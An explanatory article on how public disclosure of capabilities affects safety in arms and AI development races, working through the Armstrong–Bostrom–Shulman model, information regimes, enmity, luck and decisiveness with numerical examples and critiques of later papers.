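# Public Disclosure of Capabilities in Arms and Technology Races: When It Stabilises a Competition and When It Accelerates It

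## Races, capability evidence and beliefs

An arms race is a peacetime contest in which two states or coalitions keep adding to their weapons in response to each other. A technology race is a contest to be first with something nobody has yet, such as the atomic bomb in the early 1940s or, as some governments and companies see it, highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) today. In both, competitors act on what they believe about their own strength and their rival's, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) connects his remark with American uncertainty about German progress.

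Competitors can deliberately change each other's beliefs about a race by testing a weapon in the open, publishing a score, holding a parade or letting inspectors in, even when nobody's laboratories or arsenals have changed. It is hard to say in general whether this makes a competition safer. Suppose a minister announces, with proof, that the two sides are level. In a contest over battleships, a government that had feared it was behind may cancel an emergency building programme. In a contest to build the first weapon of a new kind, a laboratory that had thought itself two years ahead and planned a year of safety tests may cancel the tests.

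The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that equality of power may make war less likely, and in *Arms Races* (1958) he expected rapid innovation to keep the peace because it tends to bring rivals level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states which discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. The two claims are compatible because Huntington was asking about war and Emery-Xu and colleagues about accidents. But disagreement over the effects of parity recurs throughout the subject, and it depends on the kind of race, what the competitors believed beforehand and which danger is being considered.

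### New technologies and existing weapons

Huntington separated quantitative races, in which states multiply weapons they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace old weapons with new. The main issue in a quantitative race is how much each state builds, while in a qualitative race it is how soon each state has the new weapon. A state that has built up a quantitative lead through resources and effort seldom loses it, but a qualitative lead is short. France launched its first ironclad warship in November 1859, thirteen months before Britain, and by May 1861 it had fifteen built or under construction against Britain's seven. Five years later Britain had nineteen and France thirteen.

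He concluded that quantitative races are more likely to end in war because they demand ever greater sacrifices from the population. The historical support for this is thin. In a 1987 reprint of his essay, the editors classified his thirteen cases and counted four of the five that ended in war as purely quantitative. But four of the five led into the Second World War, so they are hardly independent.

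Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of race slightly differently from Huntington. His qualitative race is an endless series of short contests, while their technology race has a finish and may suddenly shift power to the winner. The usual models of conflict, in which states bargain over shares of a pie, therefore fit it poorly. Building up existing arms mainly risks war and wasted money, whereas a new technology can do harm during development. For example, a leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory caused a fatal anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and some colleagues stayed worried until after the first test.

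States also have far more control over this sort of risk than over the outbreak of war, since they can work more slowly. This difference matters for disclosure. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that better information about a rival's strength can fail to reduce the risk in technology races, although it tends to reduce the risk of war in models of quantitative races.

### Safety against performance

Precautions take time, money and computing power that a competitor could otherwise spend on getting ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off, and most later work builds on its model. Each competitor has a capability x, which it cannot change during the race, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its performance is x − s. If it wins, its technology works with probability s and causes a disaster that harms everyone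 with probability 1 − s. A competitor values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the best performer always wins, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model a better performance only raises the chance of winning. An example with invented numbers shows why closeness matters in the second model. Suppose both competitors start with safety s = 0.6, and e = 0.8. Each then expects 0.6 from winning and (1 − 0.8) × 0.6 = 0.12 from losing. If they are level, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.36. Now suppose one cuts its safety to 0.5 and, because the race is close, raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent. Its expected payoff rises to 0.7 × 0.5 +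 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.386, so it has reason to make the cut, even though the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 47 per cent. A competitor far ahead, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, might gain only three percentage points from the same cut. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.552 to 0.473, so it would keep its safety at 0.6.

Because of this trade-off, better safety techniques also may not make technology safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of such a model, opens with a case in which companies deploy systems just as risky as before, despite a breakthrough in AI safety. Developers who can reach the old level of safety with fewer resources may put the rest into performance.

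How much competitors cut corners depends on more than the gap between them. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) also considers the severity of the trade-off and the degree of enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in earlier work by Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. News that two bitter enemies are evenly matched might therefore reduce the risk.

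### Beliefs, best replies and equilibrium

A competitor rarely knows the gap between itself and its rival, so it estimates probabilities. Its prior belief is the probability it assigns before seeing a piece of evidence, and its posterior belief is the probability it assigns afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose a laboratory thinks its rival has a 30 per cent chance of being level and a 70 per cent chance of being behind. A level rival would pass a public test 80 per cent of the time, and a rival that is behind would pass it 20 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, the 30 level rivals would produce 24 passes and the 70 that are behind would produce 14. Since 24 of the 38 passes come from level rivals, a pass raises the laboratory's belief that its rival is level from 30 to about 63 per cent. A failure lowers it to about 10 per cent (6 cases in 62).

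The posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, average to the prior, so a test that can alarm the laboratory must also be able to reassure it. Evidence that would look the same whatever the truth should not change anyone's beliefs. If the rival could stage an equally impressive parade from either position, the laboratory should keep its estimate at 30 per cent.

How a competitor acts on its belief depends on what it expects the other to do. In a Nash equilibrium, no competitor can gain by changing its choice alone. In one payoff table in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the contest for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), each side gets 3 units if neither races. A side that races alone also gets 3, and the other gets 0. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, though any extra benefit from racing alone would destroy it. Armstrong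 and colleagues describe how competitors might reach a much worse equilibrium by repeatedly making small safety cuts in response to each other until neither gains from cutting further.

When competitors have private knowledge, game theorists use a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each competitor has a plan that assigns a choice to every capability it might have, and each plan is the best reply to the other plans given that competitor's beliefs. A laboratory that knows only its own capability must consider how a rival would behave if it were weak and if it were strong.

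Actions are strategic complements if more by one side makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume something close to strategic complements, in that a firm's proportional gain from advancing its own technology rises or stays the same as its rival's technology advances. In their model, two firms advance a technology while facing a constant or growing hazard of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the hazard is small relative to the profits, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When it is large, each prefers to stop if the other also stops. If the large-hazard case is simplified to one simultaneous choice, it has two equilibria, one in which both firms stop and one in which both race. Which one occurs depends on the firms' beliefs about each other.

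Actions become substitutes when a competitor learns that it is hopelessly behind and gives up the prize, but people do not always react that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and those who lagged were more likely to choose Unsafe. Participants also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. Unsafe development offered a way to catch up in that game, so the result is little evidence of how a laggard behaves when catching up is out of reach. The difference matters greatly for disclosure, because news that makes one side speed up will tend to speed up both if their actions are complements, but will lead the other side to slow down somewhat if they are substitutes.

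### What capability evidence is

Capability evidence is anything that lets an observer judge how far a competitor has progressed. Examples include a missile test, a benchmark score (an AI system's result on a standard set of tasks) and an inspector's report. It differs from knowledge of methods, which helps a rival do the same thing. American, German and Soviet physicists shared methods when they published their early findings on nuclear fission. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other capability evidence by testing hydrogen bombs in 1952 and 1953. In the model, knowledge of methods can raise a rival's x, whereas capability evidence changes only competitors' beliefs about x.

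Evidence about intentions concerns what a competitor wants, such as how much it would mind losing or whether it would ever agree to stop. Fudenberg and Koh treat one form of this as trust, a firm's confidence that its rival is not the type that keeps racing regardless. They distinguish trust from transparency, which in their model is how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and so concerns the rival's conduct. A laboratory may know precisely how advanced its rival was in spring without knowing whether the rival is still working in autumn.

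In practice, these kinds of information often come together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control treaties are rare because inspectors who check that an army is not using one weapon may learn which weapons it does use. A state may then prefer the cost of an arms race to that exposure. The problem is worst for technologies that are hard to distinguish from harmless ones and are used throughout a state's other activities.

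Even clear evidence of a capability leaves room for disagreement about how to respond. In early 2025, the success of a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, sent American technology shares down sharply and prompted talk of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that later analysis suggested a naive extrapolation of existing trends would have predicted the model's performance, and that the company's headline figure for training costs was disputed. It also notes that several analysts concluded the United States should tighten export controls rather than speed up its own work. How much observers should have updated depended on their prior expectations, and the right response depended on the policies available to them.

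### Stabilising and accelerating

Accelerating a race means raising its speed or the total effort that goes into it. Stabilising a race means lowering the danger it creates, which includes at least disaster risk (the probability that the race ends in an accident that harms all competitors) and the probability of war. Another measure, the safety level, describes what competitors do rather than how things turn out. Arms control has long used several measures of its own. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists the likelihood of war, its destructiveness and the cost of preparing for it.

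A race can speed up and still become less likely to end in disaster. If the danger ends with the race, a ten-year race with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year carries a total risk of about 18 per cent. If an announcement frightens both sides into finishing in five years, with weaker precautions that raise the yearly chance to 3 per cent, the total risk falls to about 14 per cent. This calculation leaves out the risk of war. Huntington put the greatest danger of war in the opening phase of an arms race, but he also thought that war becomes more likely just before superiority passes from one side to the other, and a faster race might bring such a moment closer.

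Formal work on AI races also finds that speed and danger can diverge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calibrates a model in which three laboratories race at a research level of 50 per cent. Without the contest for the prize, but with each laboratory still ignoring most of the hazard it imposes on the others, research drops to 0.33 per cent, yet the probability of catastrophe is still 12 per cent. Conversely, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that when risk is low and firms care little enough about the distant future, they race for ever in every equilibrium, so relentless speed can be a sign that the competitors face little danger.

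### Three information regimes

Models of disclosure usually start with three cases in which competitors' knowledge is fixed, before adding the choice of what to reveal. In the no-information regime, no competitor knows any capability, including its own. In the private-information regime, each competitor knows its own capability but only the possible values of its rivals' capabilities and how likely each value is. In the public-information regime, every competitor knows all capabilities and knows that the others do too.

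## No information, private information and public information compared

Armstrong and colleagues solved the same race under all three regimes. Competitors who know nothing run the lowest risk of disaster in the model. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much the competitors are likely to differ in strength. The formulas therefore only partly support the abstract's claim that danger grows the more competitors know, whether about themselves or about each other, because public information is sometimes safer than private information.

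### The model

Each of n competing teams independently receives a capability x between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. As before, the team with the highest score, x − s, wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Only the winner's precautions matter, because only the winner puts its technology into use.

A team that goes from full safety to none adds 1 to its score, so μ determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. With μ = 0.5, the weakest possible team could take no precautions and beat the strongest possible team that took all of them. With μ = 10, skipping all precautions would close only a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ as the average difficulty of building the technology relative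 to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

### Equilibrium safety in each regime

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they therefore choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of two teams then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, the result changes only if its rival is stronger by less than ε, so the cut raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. With more teams, there are more rivals to overtake, but overtaking any one of them is less likely to win the race. These effects cancel, so the gain is still about ε/μ.

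Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut brings an expected gain of es × ε/μ. It also makes the technology less safe in the cases where the team would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1.5 would each choose 0.75.

In the private-information regime, a team can fit its safety level to its own capability. Take two teams again, and suppose that stronger teams end up with higher scores, as they do in the solution. A team with capability x then wins with probability x/μ. If it cuts its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals who are more than ε stronger, because stronger rivals also spend more on safety and their scores bunch together. If safety rises with capability at the rate k, a rival who is stronger by δ has a score that is higher by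 only δ(1 − k). The cut therefore adds ε/(μ(1 − k)) to the chance of winning. Setting gain equal to cost gives es/(1 − k) = x, and with s = kx this becomes ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). The same steps for n teams give

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is smaller.

Even the strongest possible team, with x = μ, chooses a safety level of no more than μ/(en − e + 1) here. Because e is at most 1, this never exceeds the μ/(en) it would have chosen with no information. So learning its own strength never makes a team more careful in this model. A weak team cuts safety deeply because it has little to lose, since it would be unlikely to win at a higher safety level. The gap between its score and those of stronger teams is then smaller than the gap in capability, so the stronger teams cut safety too.

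When every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to go down to s − Δ to draw level. Overtaking would earn it about s − Δ, while accepting defeat earns it (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives

s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

Any more safety would let the runner-up overtake the leader, and any less would add risk without benefit. For example, with e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to catch up, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the runner-up's own choice as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is also 0.2 here. The two scores are therefore level, so the leader wins but has no room to be safer.

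### Disaster risk for two teams

Public information makes close races much more dangerous and lopsided ones safe. Suppose again that the teams are bitter enemies, with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, and that their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. With no information, the winner's safety level is 0.75, so the disaster risk is 0.25. With private information, the winner chooses a safety level of 1.2/2 = 0.6, and the risk is 0.40. With public information, the capability gap of 0.3 leaves the winner with a safety level of 0.3, and the risk rises to 0.70. If the weaker team's capability is only 0.1, the first two risks stay the same, but with public information the gap of 1.1 allows the winner full safety and the risk falls to zero.

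To compare the regimes before anyone knows which race it will be, Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all possible capabilities. For two teams the average is easy to find as long as no team reaches full safety. The stronger of two draws averages 2μ/3, so mean safety in the private-information regime is 2μ/(3(1 + e)). The gap averages μ/3, so mean safety in the public-information regime is μ/(3e). Disaster risk is 1 minus these figures. At higher values of μ some winners reach full safety, and the formulas change:

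| Regime | Disaster risk at low μ | Disaster risk at higher μ |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1 − μ/(2e), up to μ = 2e | 0 |
| Private information | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), up to μ = 1 + e | (1 + e)²/(3μ²) |
| Public information | 1 − μ/(3e), up to μ = e | e/μ − e²/(3μ²) |

The last entry is a shorter form of the expression in the original paper. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these risks:

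| Enmity e | Capability range μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, teams that know everyone's strength are safer than teams that know only their own, contrary to the abstract. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private information when μ and e are both low.

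The teams also do best with no information. According to the payoff formula that Bova and colleagues give for the model, each of two teams has an expected payoff of (1 − e/2) times the average safety level. In the table's first row, that is 0.375 with no information, 0.25 with private information and 0.24 with public information. If the teams could choose a regime before learning anything, they would all choose no information.

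As μ grows, risk falls much faster in the private-information regime than in the public one. With e = 1, doubling μ from 10 to 20 lowers the private risk from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent but the public risk only from 9.7 to 4.9 per cent. In the private regime, a team cuts corners only if its own capability is below en − e + 1, so a winner that cuts corners must be weak, and every other team must be weak too. The chance that one team is that weak is proportional to 1/μ, so the chance that all n teams are is proportional to 1/μⁿ. In the public regime, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are very strong. The chance of such a small gap is roughly proportional to 1/μ however many teams there are.

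Adding teams always raises the risk in the public regime, and also raises it in the no-information regime unless every team is already fully safe. In the private regime, extra teams can lower the risk because they make a weak winner less likely. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the private risk from 0.56 to 0.72 at μ = 1, but lowers it from about 0.02 to 0.005 at μ = 6. The public risk at μ = 6 rises from 0.08 to 0.19. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams is generally better than splitting them. Splitting would help only in unusual conditions, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

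### Where public information becomes the riskier

For two teams, the crossover follows from the formulas for higher values of μ. If μ is at least e + 1, public information is riskier when

e/μ − e²/(3μ²) > (e + 1)²/(3μ²).

Multiplying both sides by 3μ² gives 3eμ − e² > (e + 1)², and so

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

With e = 0.5, the crossover is at μ = 1.67. This is consistent with the table, where public information is safer at μ = 1 and riskier at μ = 2.

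The text that Emery-Xu and colleagues published online in 2023 has (e + 1)³ instead of (e + 1)², which must be a mistake. The cube would move the crossover for e = 0.5 to about 2.42 and make private information riskier than public information at μ = 2. The actual risks there are 0.19 with private information and 0.23 with public information. The cube also fits badly with their own correct explanation that the private risk falls with the square of μ when there are two teams.

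Even with the square, the formula does not locate every crossover. It holds only for μ of at least e + 1, and when e is above about 0.62 it gives a value below that. Public information is then riskier at every μ from e + 1 upwards, and the true crossover lies below e + 1, at about μ = 1.44 when e = 0.9. For complete enemies (e = 1), the two regimes are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and public information is always worse beyond that. At any lower enmity, publishing everything is safer over some range of small μ than leaving each team with its private knowledge.

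Based on this, Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret when either is higher. They also doubt that anyone could have much control over the teams' information.

### How much depends on the premises

Armstrong and colleagues described the model as simple and listed several ways to refine it, such as making capability information fuzzy, giving different pairs of teams different enmities, adding uncertainty about safety, and letting the race unfold over time. When they published it in *AI & Society* in 2016, they added to the abstract that the model would point the way to safer development if its results persisted in more realistic models.

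The strangest premise of the no-information case is that a team could be ignorant of its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues defended it by pointing out that AI researchers at the time knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be or which routes would lead there. This supports the premise only in part, because the general difficulty of AI affects all teams alike and is part of μ in the model, which every team knows. A team that has bet on one research route without knowing whether it will work is closer to being ignorant of its own strength, x. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower bound on what states know and consider private information more realistic. Their example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was based in closed cities that most maps left out. AI firms probably have a mixture of private and public information. *Cooperating against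 Catastrophe* assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a deployment lag, so rivals would know each other's past strength but not their present strength.

Ignorance would also be hard to preserve, because each team has a reason to learn its own capability. If e = 1 and μ = 1.5, a team that did so secretly while its rival stayed ignorant could raise its expected payoff from 0.375 to about 0.41. If both did so, and both knew it, they would be in the private-information regime with 0.25 each. To stay ignorant, the teams would have to forgo tests that each would like to run. Self-knowledge is not always harmful, however, and in some games of gradual escalation it has the opposite effect.

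The benefit of ignorance also depends heavily on a less obvious assumption, that the teams' capabilities are independent. Rival laboratories often draw on the same published research, hire from the same universities and buy similar equipment, so if one is strong the other probably is too. Suppose each team's capability is the sum of a shared part between 0 and 1 and a separate part between 0 and 0.5. Capabilities still run from 0 to 1.5, but the gap now depends only on the separate parts. With e = 1, the risk rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in the no-information regime and from 0.52 to 0.83 in the public regime. Ignorance is still safer, but by much less. Ignorance reduces risk when teams do not know whether they are close, and these teams know they are close even without seeing any test results.

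In real races, luck can let a team with a lower score win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that with enough luck involved, public information becomes safer than private information even between bitter enemies, although having no information remains at least as safe as private information. They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing team may run dangerous tests during the race. If both teams' precautions count equally towards safety, each team takes fewer, because precautions lower its own score while their benefit is shared with its rival. Under the paper's formula for the no-information regime, this halves the safety level of two complete enemies. With μ = 1.5 and no luck, the level falls from 0.75 to 0.375, so even without information the teams would face a disaster risk of more than 60 per cent.

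The model is also static, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, it does not address what teams can observe about each other or how they might coordinate over time. A narrow gap can still be safer for bitter rivals when a model includes timing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks, finds that this can hold when the laggard is fairly capable. A laggard that has to gamble to get ahead may be more dangerous than one that has already caught up.

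Enmity can also change, and it depends on more than hostility. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, even bitter rivals would have little reason to cut corners over a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, though the model's scale can hide this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) counts the harm from disaster separately. That harm can exceed the value of a safe victory, so losing control of a superintelligent system can be worse than living under a rival's supremacy. Armstrong and colleagues' model can accommodate this, but a worse disaster then appears as lower enmity. Suppose a government values victory at 1, defeat at −1 and disaster at −9. If these values are rescaled so that disaster is 0 and victory is 1, defeat becomes 0.8, and the government's enmity is only 0.2, however much it hates its rival.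 Between two such governments, public information would be safer than private information up to a μ of about 2.5.

Policy can lower enmity as well. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which firms pledge in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then hurts less, because the winner keeps less and some of the money goes to causes that the losers also value. If the firms pledge half and value donated money at 80 per cent of money they keep, an enmity of 0.9 becomes an effective enmity of 0.5. This can change which regime is safer. At μ = 1.6 and e = 0.9, the risk is 0.46 with public information and 0.44 with private information. The clause lowers these risks to 0.28 and 0.29, making public information slightly safer. Lowering enmity matters far more here than changing the regime, since it cuts the private risk by about a third and the public risk by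 nearly two fifths.

An agreement of this kind requires some trust, which secrecy can damage, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote to their advice about locking up knowledge. Bova and colleagues give some reason to think that openness would help, or at least do no harm. They find that once firms know each other's capabilities, the range of windfall clauses that all of them would accept is often wider than it was before any leader had emerged. Firms that joined earlier would also rarely want to withdraw after learning where they stood. However, they assume that the winner honours its pledge, and they recognise that a firm with such a powerful technology might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

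If openness does reduce enmity, comparing the regimes at a fixed e is misleading. For two complete enemies (e = 1) with μ = 2, the risk is 0.33 with private information and 0.42 with public information. But if publishing their capabilities lowered e to about 0.76, the risk with public information would also be 0.33, and any further fall would make openness safer. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas don't show whether disclosure would have that effect, because they treat enmity as a fixed input.

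## Decisiveness: how far a small lead settles the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the two-competitor version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Luck gives competitors less reason to reduce their precautions, because a small reduction no longer decides who wins. It also lets a weak competitor with poor precautions win sometimes. They conclude that enough luck makes public information safer than private information, but this conclusion depends on a questionable step in their solution for the private-information case.

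### How luck enters the race

If k is performance, meaning capability minus safety (x − s), competitor i beats competitor j with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. Economists call this a logistic contest success function. Suppose two equally capable competitors choose safety levels of 0.5 and 0.6, so that the first leads by 0.1. At m = 2 it wins 55 per cent of the time, and at m = 20 it wins 88 per cent of the time. At m = 0 every race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the higher score always wins. The formula gives the same result as adding a random amount of luck to each score, with smaller values of m spreading the luck more widely.

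*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, connects m with the number of routes researchers might have to search. If developers can reach advanced AI by running known methods on more computers, m is high because the best-equipped developer will probably get there first. If success depends on an algorithm nobody has found, m is low.

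A tiny safety cut ε raises a competitor's chance of winning by about mP(1 − P)ε, which is mε/4 when the scores are level. If both competitors have safety s, the cut brings a gain of es × mε/4 and, as before, costs ε/2. Setting these equal gives the safety level of two rivals who know that they are equally capable:

s = 2/(me), or 1 if that is smaller.

With e = 0.9, they choose 0.56 at m = 4 but only 0.11 at m = 20.

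### Close races and lopsided races

With luck added, publicity still makes close rivals cut safety and distant rivals compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the public-information race has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies (plans without randomisation) for every m above zero. They have no general formula for it, so they solve it by computer. Solving the equilibrium conditions for e = 0.9 gives these results:

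| Capability gap | m | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 50% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 83% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.15 | 95% | 0.04 |

A known wide gap makes a race safer almost entirely because the leader can take full safety precautions and still expect to win. A bitter laggard still skimps on safety, and the race is fairly safe only because the laggard seldom wins. So when the outcome depends more on luck, close races become much safer and lopsided races slightly more dangerous.

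### Comparing the three regimes

With no information, both competitors choose

s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), or 1 if that is smaller.

Here F is the distribution of capability plus luck, so F(μ) − F(0) is the probability that their sum lies between 0 and μ. Without luck this probability is 1, which gives the earlier formula μ/(2e). As luck spreads the sum more widely, the probability falls and safety rises. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, safety is 0.80 without luck, 0.93 at m = 7 and 1 at m = 4.

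For private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues give

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ, or 1 if that is smaller,

where the integral runs over all values of c up to x. They state as theorems that risk rises with m in both of these regimes, unless it is zero, and that having no information is never riskier than having private information. For public information they prove only that risk is higher when m is unlimited than when it is close to zero. In their simulations the risk rises steeply with m and then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

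The other two comparisons rest on less. To argue that having no information is at least as safe as public information, Emery and colleagues plot the difference for three values of enmity and three capability ranges and find no exception. To show that the ranking of public and private information depends on m, they use a numerical example. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer below about m = 6 and riskier above it. The draft gives the winner's average safety at m = 4 as 0.64 with private information and 0.69 with public information. At m = 7 the figures are 0.55 and 0.53. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside them. This must be a misprint for 0.9, since two such mild rivals who knew each other's capabilities would choose full safety at m = 4.)

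Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to how strongly competitors respond to luck. In a highly decisive race with public information, the two scores are almost level, as they are without luck, and a small cut has the greatest effect on who wins when scores are level. If m falls from 20 to 10, the gain from a tiny cut at level scores halves, and both sides become more careful. With private information, a competitor faces a rival whose score could be well above or below its own. Luck makes a cut less useful against a rival with nearly the same score but more useful against one further away. If competitors keep the strategies they would use without luck, the same drop in m reduces the average gain for a competitor of middling capability by only about 6 per cent, so it has little reason to change its strategy.

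This explains why known close rivals respond so strongly, but it does not show which regime is safer overall. The private-information solution also treats luck differently from the public one. In the logistic function, luck affects performance after competitors have chosen their safety levels. In the proof of the private-information formula, Emery and colleagues add luck to the rival's capability, then assign the rival the safety level that fits the altered capability. A lucky rival therefore chooses a higher safety level, which offsets part of its luck. This means luck has less effect in the private race than in the public race with the same m.

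The difference is large enough to matter. Take a competitor with capability 0.72 at m = 4. The published formula gives it a safety level of 0.53. If its rival followed the formula and luck acted on performance, it would do better to choose about 0.62. There is no simple formula for the equilibrium in that case, but solving it numerically gives the fourth column of this table, which shows disaster risk for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9:

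| m | No information | Private, published formula | Private, luck acting on performance | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| No luck | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When luck is treated the same way in the two regimes, private information is safer than public information at both m = 4 and m = 7, so the ranking no longer changes between them. Having no information is still the safest. The last row also shows that the plotted case is unusual, because its private and public information are equally risky when there is no luck.

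Public information can still be safer when enmity is low and capabilities vary little. It was already safer there without luck, and a small amount of luck would not change that. But the plotted case only weakly supports the advice Emery-Xu and colleagues draw from it, to make capabilities public while research is uncertain and keep them private when the race is nearly decided. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

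### When the loser can also cause a disaster

When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' precautions count, they give the winner's safety level a weight γ, between one half and 1, and the loser's a weight 1 − γ. With no information, this multiplies the equilibrium safety level (before the cap at 1) by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

When μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 10, the disaster risk rises from 0.11 at γ = 1 to 0.51 with equal weights, because each side shares the benefit of its precautions with its rival.

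With private information, two further changes partly offset each other. Weak competitors take more care when enmity is less than complete, since their precautions now matter even if they lose, but fairly strong competitors, who are more likely to win, become the most reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that overall risk rises, although their proof treats luck in the same way as before. For public information they have only simulations, at m = 5 and m = 10, which also show more risk as the loser's share grows. High decisiveness and shared responsibility each increase the danger from the other, so a race can become extremely dangerous even between rivals who are not especially hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers facing such a race should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

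### Evidence that changes beliefs about decisiveness

The model assumes that m is constant and that both competitors know it. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. They interpret the race for the atomic bomb as one in which m rose as physicists became surer of what a bomb would require. They also point out that a state might cut corners just because it believes its rival considers the race decisive. By the same reasoning, hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk even if it is wrong.

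A public test can therefore show both how strong a competitor is and how much strength matters. If a laboratory passes a difficult test simply by using more computing power, its rivals may conclude that resources will decide the race, which raises their estimate of m. If it passes with an unexpected new method, they may conclude that anyone could find the next one, which lowers their estimate.

When two rivals know that they are level, the gain from a small cut in safety is proportional to m, so if they are unsure of m, they act on its average. With e = 0.9 and equal chances that m is 2 or 10, the average is 6 and they choose a safety level of 0.37, for a disaster risk of 0.63. Evidence that m is 10 would raise the risk to 0.78, while evidence that m is 2 would lead them to choose full safety and reduce the risk to zero. The average risk with the evidence is 0.39, so producing it is worthwhile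 on average even though it may raise the risk. But if m is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the rivals choose full safety as long as they are unsure. Evidence can then only do harm, because proof that m is 3 would create a risk of 0.26. Evidence about decisiveness helps most when competitors are already cutting safety because they fear that the race is decisive.

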